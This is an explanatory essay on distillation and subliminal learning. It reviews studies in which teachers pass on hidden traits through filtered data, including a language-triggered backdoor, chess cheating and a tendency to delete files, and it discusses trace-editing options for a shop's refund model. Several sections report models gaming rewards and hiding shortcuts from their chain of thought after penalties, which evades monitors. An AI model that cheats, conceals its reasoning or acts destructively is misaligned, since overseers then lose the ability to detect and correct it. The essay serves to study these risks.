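In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass on a preference through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instructions tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
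2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instructions, trains on the remaining numbers.
4. Researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

This is context distillation on training examples that the instructions should not affect, yet the student often acquires the preference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used such students to interpret the prompts for an image generator, which then drew the preferred animal more often.

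Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies, and filtered out numbers with negative associations. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used ordinary text and mathematics as training data and found that students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned, but remained less misaligned than their teachers. An aligned teacher could also correct a misaligned student.

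The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning traces, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). A student can therefore still pick up traits from the teacher's other outputs after its reasoning traces are deleted.

### How a shared starting point helps

Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues found traits passed from teacher to student mainly when both were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

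A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher slightly away from them. According to the summary in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), if the student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, that step can't move it further from the teacher as measured by the loss used in the teacher's own training.

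Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. A higher a makes the model fonder of cats, and its choice of numbers depends on 2a + b. Training the teacher to love cats raises a to 0.1, so 2a + b rises from 0 to 0.2. The student is trained only on the teacher's numbers, and each of its parameters changes in proportion to that parameter's effect on the numbers. With a step size of 0.1, a rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 and b rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. The student has moved 40% of the way to the teacher's fondness for cats without training on any data about them.

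The same reasoning applies to billions of parameters. Write Δ for the small change that training made to the teacher, and J for the table of how strongly each parameter affects the outputs that the student imitates. The teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, the student's first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is proportional to

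Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student can't step in the opposite direction. If the outputs don't reflect the teacher's change at all, the student doesn't move.

A student with a different starting point may use its parameters differently. If its choice of numbers depends on −2a + b, matching the same 0.2 lowers a to −0.04, and its preference for cats weakens.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first step near the shared start, so the student could drift away later. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that the overlap can last for many steps, at least in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

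### Which outputs carry the trait

Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the tokens that pass a teacher's preference to its student. Given the same unfinished list of numbers, teachers with different favourite animals usually wrote the same next token, but occasionally wrote different ones. When students skipped these few "divergence tokens" in training, the preference no longer passed, as Nief and colleagues report. Paraphrasing the training data also stopped the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

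Blank and colleagues examined how such tokens could affect which animals a model prefers. They measured the average change that the cat instructions made to the teacher's internal activity. Adding this change, called a steering vector, to an ordinary model made it write numbers that taught students to prefer cats. Removing it from the instructed teacher almost stopped the transfer. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing that part of its training removed more than half of the effect.

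One vector can therefore change both the model's favourite animal and its choice of numbers. The effect on numbers differs between models, which would explain why many preferences don't transfer from one model to another. Some preferences don't transfer even when the teacher and student are the same model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector didn't change the model's stated favourite, and students didn't acquire the preference.

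Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard opening instructions in every prompt. The best setting raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when the test left those instructions out. They used LoRA to train these students, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect by training all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't essential.

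### Skills, cheating and deleted files

The early experiments used simple preferences for animals or trees. Dubiński and colleagues tried more complicated traits. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer ordinary instructions, and removed every example that mentioned letters or spelling. A student built from the same base model and trained on the remaining answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

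Another teacher had learned to cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students that learned from its probabilities for number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students of ordinary teachers cheated no more than before.

Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, from teacher to student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities for numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. A student trained only on the numbers needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise found that a triggered refusal passed much more readily through probabilities than through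 text.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a trait that could do damage, a tendency to delete files and accounts. They used 150 tasks to train a teacher to do this, then had it write plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results. The plans averaged 9 to 14 words. A filter discarded every plan with a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe".

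The student then faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% before training. A student whose teacher had learned only reversible actions reached 6.9%, so part of the rise came from learning to act at once instead of investigating. The effect ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. In a simulation where actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

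The filter may have contributed to the transfer. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the set of tasks that remained might have carried information about the teacher. A reviewer who approved every remaining plan would not have noticed this.

### When the student comes from another model

Three of these experiments also used a student built on a different model from the teacher's.

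| Tendency measured | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Names the cat (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*) | 57–80% after training | 0% before, a few percent after |
| Counts letters correctly (Dubiński and colleagues) | 27.3% before, 59.8% after | 9.8% before, 9.5% after |
| Chooses a destructive action first (Dang and colleagues) | 1.2% before, 35.5% after | 16.2% before, 25.5% after |

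Tang and colleagues studied the question more systematically by training thousands of small students on numbers and counting how many ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than every student in a comparison group. When the teacher and student shared a base model, 97% did. The figure was 19% when the two models had different starting parameters and had read their training text in a different order, and 14% when they came from different model families. Among the students that passed this test, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 points with a shared base model, 0.8 with different starting parameters and text order, and 2.5 across families. A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from sampled text.

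It mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Preferences then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Even when the text never mentioned an animal, the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities than an ordinary model would, and the student could learn from those probabilities. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Traits therefore pass more easily when a developer trains a student on its own teacher's probabilities than when an outsider trains one on collected text.

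Ordinary prose can also transmit more than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin from one model family to another.

### Correct answers from a teacher that accepts harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a setup closer to everyday distillation. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this served its task, and another to avoid that risk. Both copies then solved science and engineering questions step by step. They kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and used the correct solutions to train students built on other base models.

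In the test scenarios, a model managing some operation must choose between its objective and people's safety. The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. When the students wrote their own solutions and the teachers only scored them, the differences were smaller, at 7 and 9 points.

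About 2% of the tokens in the solutions were divergence tokens. Leaving them out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the solutions didn't eliminate the gap, although paraphrasing had destroyed the signal in the earlier work.

Later safety training also had mixed success. Tang and Yen trained students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of an unmodified one to prefer safer replies. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen.

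The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model and almost absent with Granite. The teachers' attitudes did not consistently affect whether students refused dangerous requests, so a standard refusal test could have missed the change.

The teachers could word their solutions differently in many places. Every answer was correct, so if the students had seen only the final multiple-choice letters, both sets of training data would have been identical and no trait could have passed. Similarly, a bare "approved" or "declined" can carry much less of a hidden trait than a long, friendly reply. Bare decisions can still pass on a bias that is visible in the decisions themselves, such as refusing rude customers.

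### Abilities that stay behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation can fail to pass on some of a teacher's abilities. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to make uninformative predictions on Korean. This "unlearning" only suppressed the model's ability in Korean, and a little more training on Korean restored it.

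They then trained a new student, starting from random parameters, to match the suppressed model's probabilities. It learned English and copied the teacher's failure in Korean. When the researchers tried to teach it Korean, it learned the language much more slowly than the teacher had relearned it. They got similar results with a model that could still add and subtract but whose multiplication and division had been suppressed.

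The student's starting point also matters. Lee and colleagues trained two students to match a model that had never seen Korean. One started from random parameters and the other from the original bilingual model. Both matched their teacher almost perfectly, but the second quickly regained its Korean when it was trained on Korean again. It had kept the ability from its own earlier training rather than acquiring it from the teacher's answers.

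Both this result and subliminal learning can hold because they differ in what the teacher's outputs reveal and in where the student starts.

| Student's starting point | A trait that affects the teacher's outputs | An ability that the teacher has suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own base model | Often passes, even through unrelated data | Remains if the base model already had it |
| Another trained model | Sometimes passes, usually more weakly through sampled text | Depends on what that model already knew |
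| Random parameters | Visible behaviour passes | Mostly stays behind |

A teacher's preference for cats slightly changes the numbers it writes, whereas good suppression hides most signs of an ability. A new student also lacks the structure needed to turn a faint signal into a trait. Tang and colleagues found that students taken from the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps acquired almost no preference, even from a strongly biased teacher.

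Starting from random parameters is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ stands for the parameters, N is random noise, β sets the noise's strength and α controls how much of the old model is lost. A higher α made the suppressed ability harder to restore, but the repair took more computation. In the strongest version, the ability was as hard to restore as in a model retrained on filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining. In a more realistic test with dangerous knowledge, the repaired model scored about 5 points lower on a general knowledge test.

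### Giving a student a character on purpose

Developers also use distillation to give a model a particular character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training* with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. For each persona they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with these statements in its prompt. The student answered the same questions without them, and the researchers then trained it towards the teacher's answers and away from its own.

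The researchers then trained the student on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself. This added to what it had learned from the teacher. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, the trained student continued from there, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84 for three students after distillation alone, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the extra training. Without that training, the students more often fell back into the usual helpful tone.

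Long conversations also weaken a model's character. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a persona in their prompt gradually became more like the same models without one, especially when the conversation had a practical goal. Research reviewed in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that models drift from their usual assistant character particularly in conversations about their own nature or with vulnerable users.

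The training method affects how quickly a model loses its character over a long conversation. *OSPD* (2026) measured how consistently models kept to a persona as conversations grew from 10 to 60 turns. A conventionally fine-tuned model's score fell from 82.0 to 60.0. The score of a model trained by on-policy self-distillation, with feedback on its own long conversations, fell only from 88.2 to 83.0. This model had been trained to recover from its own small lapses, and a student that only copies finished replies gets no such training.

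### Refusing dangerous requests

Students don't reliably inherit a teacher's refusals, with or without its reasoning. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training three students on a teacher's safe replies made them easier to trick into giving harmful answers. This was partly due to the choice of replies. When the students learned only from simple refusals, the tricks' success rate rose by 7 points for one student and fell by 2 and 7 points for the others. The students got worse at math either way. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes the same trade-off for reasoning models, where training on short standard refusals can restore refusing but may greatly reduce reasoning ability.

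Few studies compare training with and without traces on the same safety examples. In the *ThinkSafe* experiment described earlier, removing the safety reasoning made two larger students more harmful and a very small one slightly less harmful. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) found that students trained without the trace did worse on every measure, including judging when to refuse. That task involved conflicting documents rather than dangerous requests, and the comparison used one short prompt format.

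*ThinkSafe* also reports that one distilled reasoning model became 25.3% safer after learning from safety data produced by a teacher from a different model family, but training across families consistently reduced reasoning ability.

Training a student on its teacher's reasoning traces doesn't guarantee that the student will use its own traces the same way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusals by a Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 depended largely on the opening sentence of the trace, while gpt-oss-20b reached its decision more gradually. The student may have learned only to imitate the appearance of deliberation, though the two models also differ in other ways.

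A model may recognise a danger in its reasoning trace and still not refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track signs of an upcoming refusal inside several reasoning models. The signs were strong in the middle of the trace but dropped sharply at its last tokens. A developer therefore has to test the student's final behaviour, whether or not its training data included traces.

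### The same manner with different values

Student models often write like their teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce a teacher's characteristic sentence patterns, which can help to identify the teacher. But a model's values show in what it chooses when its aims conflict, and those choices are hard to predict from its style.

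Maiya and colleagues asked versions of Llama where to buy steroids. The sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one spoke of rivers carving stone, but all the versions refused. Their malicious persona, by contrast, was instructed to give advice that seemed helpful but would mislead the user, so a pleasant tone was part of the harm. Tang and Yen's two students made different choices, although both had learned from correct solutions with no explicit discussion of safety.

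The shop's student may therefore apologise just like the support model and still treat customers differently. The shop should compare the two models' decisions on difficult cases, such as a rude customer with a valid claim or a polite one who asks for help with a false receipt, and repeat some of these cases late in a long conversation. To learn whether a difference came from the teacher, it would also need a comparison student trained on another teacher's answers, as with the refund rule.

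## Could the teacher release a cleaned-up trace instead?

A provider can release a cleaned-up trace, but it should edit a copy after the teacher has answered rather than train the teacher to write presentable traces. That training can teach a model to stop mentioning something it still does. An edited copy can leave out a figure such as the refund limit and still show a student how to work through a claim.

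### Why developers leave traces unedited

Suppose the shop finds that some of its support model's traces mention a customer's rudeness before a refusal, and it penalizes every such trace during training. The model can avoid the penalty by treating rude customers fairly, or by refusing them as before without mentioning their rudeness. Both earn the same reward. If the model learns to do the second, the traces look better, but staff can no longer find the bias by searching them.

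OpenAI described this problem when it released o1 in September 2024. It wanted to be able to read traces for signs that a model was manipulating its users. That required the model to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also didn't want users to see traces without that training, so it hid them, showed summaries, and taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. It gave competitive advantage as another reason for hiding them.

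The secrecy and faithfulness arguments conflict. If a developer trains its teacher to keep secrets out of the trace, people have more reason to doubt that the trace is faithful. The developer can leave traces unedited to keep them informative, but then it has more reason not to publish them.

OpenAI's position has changed little. It still releases only summaries of its hosted models' traces, and *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* says the company still aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning. An automated check had found that OpenAI accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a trace), but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, reviewed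 the analysis and mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a similar accident in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning, and this had a measurable effect.

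The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of cheating are proportional to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It mentioned 89 of the first 100 and took about 11 silently, then mentioned 80 of the later 126 and took about 46 silently. Someone reading the traces would have found nearly as many shortcuts as before but missed about four times as many. The model also seems to have written less about cheating in each trace, which would explain why its use of cheating-related vocabulary fell much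 more than the number of shortcuts it mentioned.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only two runs. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that OpenAI had warned of the same danger earlier. In experiments with the small model Qwen3-4B, hiding shortcuts also spread to tasks the penalty had never covered.

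Anthropic accidentally exposed traces to its graders in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if developers use such models' traces to start off later models' reasoning, those later models could partly inherit the obfuscated thinking. A student would then learn from traces that look complete but leave out some of what the teacher did.

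### Rewarding only the answer

Hiding the trace from graders doesn't fully protect it, because rewarding only the answer can still change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) describes two ways this can happen.

The first is that the same model writes both texts, so if it learns to write guarded answers, it may also start to write guarded traces.

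The second follows from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Suppose the grader sees only the answer y and gives it a reward R(y). A standard update changes the model's parameters in proportion to

R(y) · ∇ log p(r, y|x) = R(y) · [ ∇ log p(r|x) + ∇ log p(y|r, x) ]

where r is the trace and ∇ gives the direction of change that makes a text more likely. The first term in the brackets changes how likely the model is to write that trace, even though the grader never read it.

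Suppose the shop penalises answers that reveal the $180 limit. When the trace quotes the limit, 20% of answers reveal it, compared with 2% when the trace doesn't. Traces that quote the limit therefore lead to a penalty ten times as often, so training makes them rarer. The model learns to keep the figure out of its reasoning because that helps keep it out of the answer.

Drori and colleagues tested two remedies. One uses separate models for the trace and the answer, and the other applies the penalty only to the answer's tokens, which removes the first term from the update. Both gave a better balance between monitorability and performance than ordinary training. In Google's comparison run, talk of cheating didn't fall even without these remedies, which suggests that the indirect effect can be small.

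### Five ways to share less than the full trace

None of the options below changes the teacher's training. They differ in what they hide, what a student can learn from them, and how far anyone can trust the resulting rationale.

| Option | What it hides in the refund case | What the student can learn | What happens to faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the trace | The $180 and the 90 days, but perhaps not that account history matters | Which facts to check | The summary may omit a factor that the trace mentioned |
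| Trace rewritten after the answer | Whatever the editor removes | The order of the checks, without the figures | The original is unchanged, but the copy may describe it badly |
| Trace that the student reads but doesn't learn to write | Nothing, from people who handle the data | To reach the answer through its own reasoning | The student's reasons are its own, and may or may not be true |
| Full probabilities | The rule's wording and motive | How close each case was to the limit | There are no stated reasons to check |
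| Student's own rationales, kept if the answer is right | The teacher's whole trace | A way of reaching the teacher's answers | A right answer can come with an invented reason |

In the boots case, the summary reads "checked the price and the account history". This hides both figures but reveals the exception, which bare answers conceal best, so a fraudster who reads it knows what to test for. Protecting the exception would require vaguer wording, such as "checked whether the order qualified", from which the student would learn almost nothing. Training students to imitate summaries is also risky, since students trained this way lost most of their test scores.

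### Editing a copy of the trace

Instead of editing the trace, the shop could tell the teacher to keep the limit out of its reasoning, but most models in the experiments on private data ignored such an instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this weakness as reassuring, because a model that can't control its trace would have difficulty hiding anything there. However, Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control than other models. The shop could get a trace without the limit from a teacher like that, but it would have less reason to trust the rest of the trace.

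Editing the trace afterwards avoids this trade-off. The shop could rewrite the trace for the boots as "Boots, $140. That's within the limit. But this account has had too many recent refunds, so no refund. Offer a repair." The student can learn from this text that there are two checks, and infer the figures from the decisions.

The edited trace also makes the exception easier to learn. With bare answers, only refusals of claims up to $180 reveal it, about one request in 556 in the earlier example. If the teacher works through both checks on every claim, the traces for larger claims reveal it too, which raises the rate more than fivefold, to one request in 100. But anyone who reads the reasoning of a student trained on these traces will learn that frequent refunds count against a customer.

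A rewritten trace can also look sound but be nearly useless for training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such traces in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, to deter copying. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite the traces of their teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They instructed it to make the traces bad training material while keeping the answers correct and the text coherent.

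They found the best instruction by trial and error. One model proposed candidate instructions, and the researchers scored each one, p, by training small stand-in students:

f(p) = average of [ accuracy after original traces − accuracy after traces rewritten under p ]

The proposing model then received the scores and generated better instructions. Training on traces rewritten with the best instruction reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces, leaving it below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. Students performed even worse when the rewritten traces were paraphrased before training.

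The teacher's measured accuracy went up, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. These corrections help users but make the traces less faithful. When the rewriting model fixed a mistake, the published trace ends in an answer the teacher never reached, so someone who used these traces to judge the teacher would overestimate it.

Milder editing does less damage. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues cite earlier work by Ding and colleagues, who removed the model's self-talk and moved each conclusion ahead of its reasoning. This preserved the meaning better and had only a limited effect on students. A provider could edit this way if it wants customers to learn from its traces, or use the harsher method if it wants to stop them. A customer can't easily tell from reading the traces which method was used, and would have to train a small student on a sample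 to find out.

The harsher method may also be less effective than it looks, because Ma, Yeoh and colleagues tested it only on students trained to imitate the traces. Reinforcement learning almost undid the effect of antidistillation sampling at moderate settings, and it might repair this damage too.

The same technique can mark traces instead of spoiling them. The researchers inserted a secret pairing of a trigger and a response into 10% of the traces, then checked whether students had learned it. With five questions, they identified a Llama-3.1-8B student in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. For a smaller Llama, the detection rate was 55% after five questions and 99% after twenty. A provider mainly worried about copying could therefore release useful traces and look for the mark in competitors' models, but this would not protect a confidential rule.

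### Reading the trace without learning to write it

A developer can also show the student the whole trace but train it only on the answer. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that made the information argument, tried this in *EKLAV* on reranking, which means sorting search results by relevance. During training, the student's input included the teacher's trace, but the loss covered only the answer. After training, the student got no trace and wrote its own reasoning.

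In one task, the student judged whether a passage was relevant to a question. The prompt included half of the teacher's trace, with sentences that gave the verdict filtered out. The other half came just before the answer. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the list. Four students of 4 to 14 billion parameters scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher with this method than with training on traces and answers.

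Leaving the trace out of the loss wasn't enough to produce the gain. Qwen3-8B scored 31.5 with ordinary trace supervision and 34.2 with the new method. It scored 30.3 when the whole trace stayed just before the answer but was left out of the loss, with nothing added to the prompt. This task had no comparison with students trained on answers alone.

The second task, ranking tables of data, did include that comparison. Here the prompt contained the complete trace. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average over four tests from sources related to the training data and four from other sources.

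| Training | Related sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 84.2 |
| Answers alone | 63.0 | 85.0 |
| Traces and answers | 66.4 | 87.5 |
| Trace in the prompt, loss on the answer | 67.4 | 90.5 |

Much of the last row's advantage comes from giving a readable ranking more often. On the four tests from other sources, the student trained to write traces failed to give one for 2.3% to 14.5% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the new method, and each failure scored zero. If we count only readable rankings, that student averages about 95.6 and the new method 91.1. The failures may have fallen on harder questions, which would inflate the 95.6, but the new method's lead on these tests isn't good evidence of better judgement. On the related sources, doubling the trace-writing student's token limit raised its average to 67.9, slightly above the new method's.

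A firm that pays for each token might still prefer the new method. In passage ranking, it reduced training computation by 24% to 32% and inference time by 15% to 33%. The student's traces averaged 198 words instead of 312.

The student trained with the new method also gave answers more closely connected to its reasoning than the student trained to write traces did. Singh, Singh and colleagues counted how often and how recently each trace mentioned each table, and calculated how much knowing this reduced the uncertainty about the student's first choice. The reduction was 37% with no training, 32% after training on answers alone, 26% with the new method and 14% with ordinary trace supervision. So every kind of training weakened the connection, and learning to write the teacher's traces weakened it most. This measures association, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the choice.

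In exploratory tests on mathematics, training on the traces themselves worked better. That fits the theory of learning from steps.

The method may have another weakness with the refund rule, because the trace contains the $180 limit and the question doesn't. In reranking, the question and documents contain everything the student needs for its decision. If the limit is in the student's prompt during training, training does little to make the student memorize it, and the prompt won't contain it in use. Replacing the figure in the trace with "the limit" would force the student to learn it from the decisions. No one seems to have tried this method on a hidden rule.

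### Sharing probabilities inside the company

A developer that owns the teacher can discard the traces and keep the teacher's full output probabilities, but these reveal little once the trace has settled the decision. The shop could instead have the teacher decide without a trace, or run the teacher on each claim many times and count the decisions. If 80 of 100 runs approve a $175 claim, the student can learn from that 80% approval rate without seeing any of the traces.

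Full probabilities can also reveal things that the text doesn't. Students in the animal experiments learned from the raised probabilities of names that the teacher never wrote. Similarly, after a dollar sign in a reply, the support model may give "180" an unusually high probability even when it writes "140". This is a reason to keep the probabilities inside the company, or to leave tokens for prices out of the loss.

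### Letting the student write its own rationales

The last option uses only the teacher's answers. The student writes a rationale and an answer to each question, and the developer keeps the rationale for training if the answer matches the teacher's. Zelikman and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this method, STaR, in 2022. When the model got a question wrong, STaR showed it the correct answer and asked for a rationale. Later experiments found this practice harmful in mathematics.

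Checking that a rationale reaches the right answer is a strong test in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom gives the right number, but a weak test for refund decisions. Suppose the student refuses a $400 claim because it is "over the $300 limit". The refusal is correct, so the developer keeps the rationale even though the limit it cites is wrong. With the same spread of claims as before, a $300 limit gives the right decision 88% of the time, so most rationales that cite it will pass.

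The shop can make the test stricter by applying each rationale's stated limit to ten other claims and keeping the rationale only if the limit gives the teacher's decision on all ten. Ten random claims would catch a $300 limit, which is wrong on 12% of claims, about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). They would catch a $200 limit only 18% of the time, because it is wrong on 2% of claims. Ten claims spread between $150 and $210 would catch the $200 limit about 98% of the time.

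This filter rewards traces based on their answers, so the indirect pressure that Drori and colleagues describe can apply here too. It also makes secrecy harder to keep, because the better the filter works, the more often the real limit will appear in the student's own rationales.

### Customers, developers and auditors

An outside customer usually gets answers and summaries. If the shop rents its teacher, student-written rationales suit it best, because it wrote the refund rule and can check each rationale against that rule with a few lines of code. A customer that wants a general skill such as mathematics has no such rule. Reconstructed traces have worked well for these skills, and traces lightly edited by the provider might too, but the provider may not allow customers to train on its output.

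An in-house developer has the most freedom. The shop runs an open model on its own machines, so it could store the original traces unedited, restrict who reads them, and make a separate copy for training with the figures removed. It should never train the teacher on the edited traces or reward it for writing traces like them. The student will still learn to write edited traces, so staff who later investigate its decisions should expect its reasoning to leave out what the editor removed. For a yes-or-no decision like a refund, the shop could train another student on probabilities and see whether the edited traces improve the results.

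An auditor needs the teacher's original traces, because a summary or an edited trace could omit the sentence about a rude customer that the auditor is looking for. Training on answers alone leaves the auditor no reasoning to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The auditor should also ask whether the teacher's reasoning was ever penalized, since Google's traces became less informative without anyone editing them.

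An auditor could check the full reasoning while keeping it confidential. The large providers already include an encrypted copy of it with each response. If a customer disputed a refund decision, the shop could in principle pass that copy to an auditor, and the provider could decrypt it for the auditor alone. The auditor would then read the trace that preceded the decision, and neither the shop nor the customer would need to see it.
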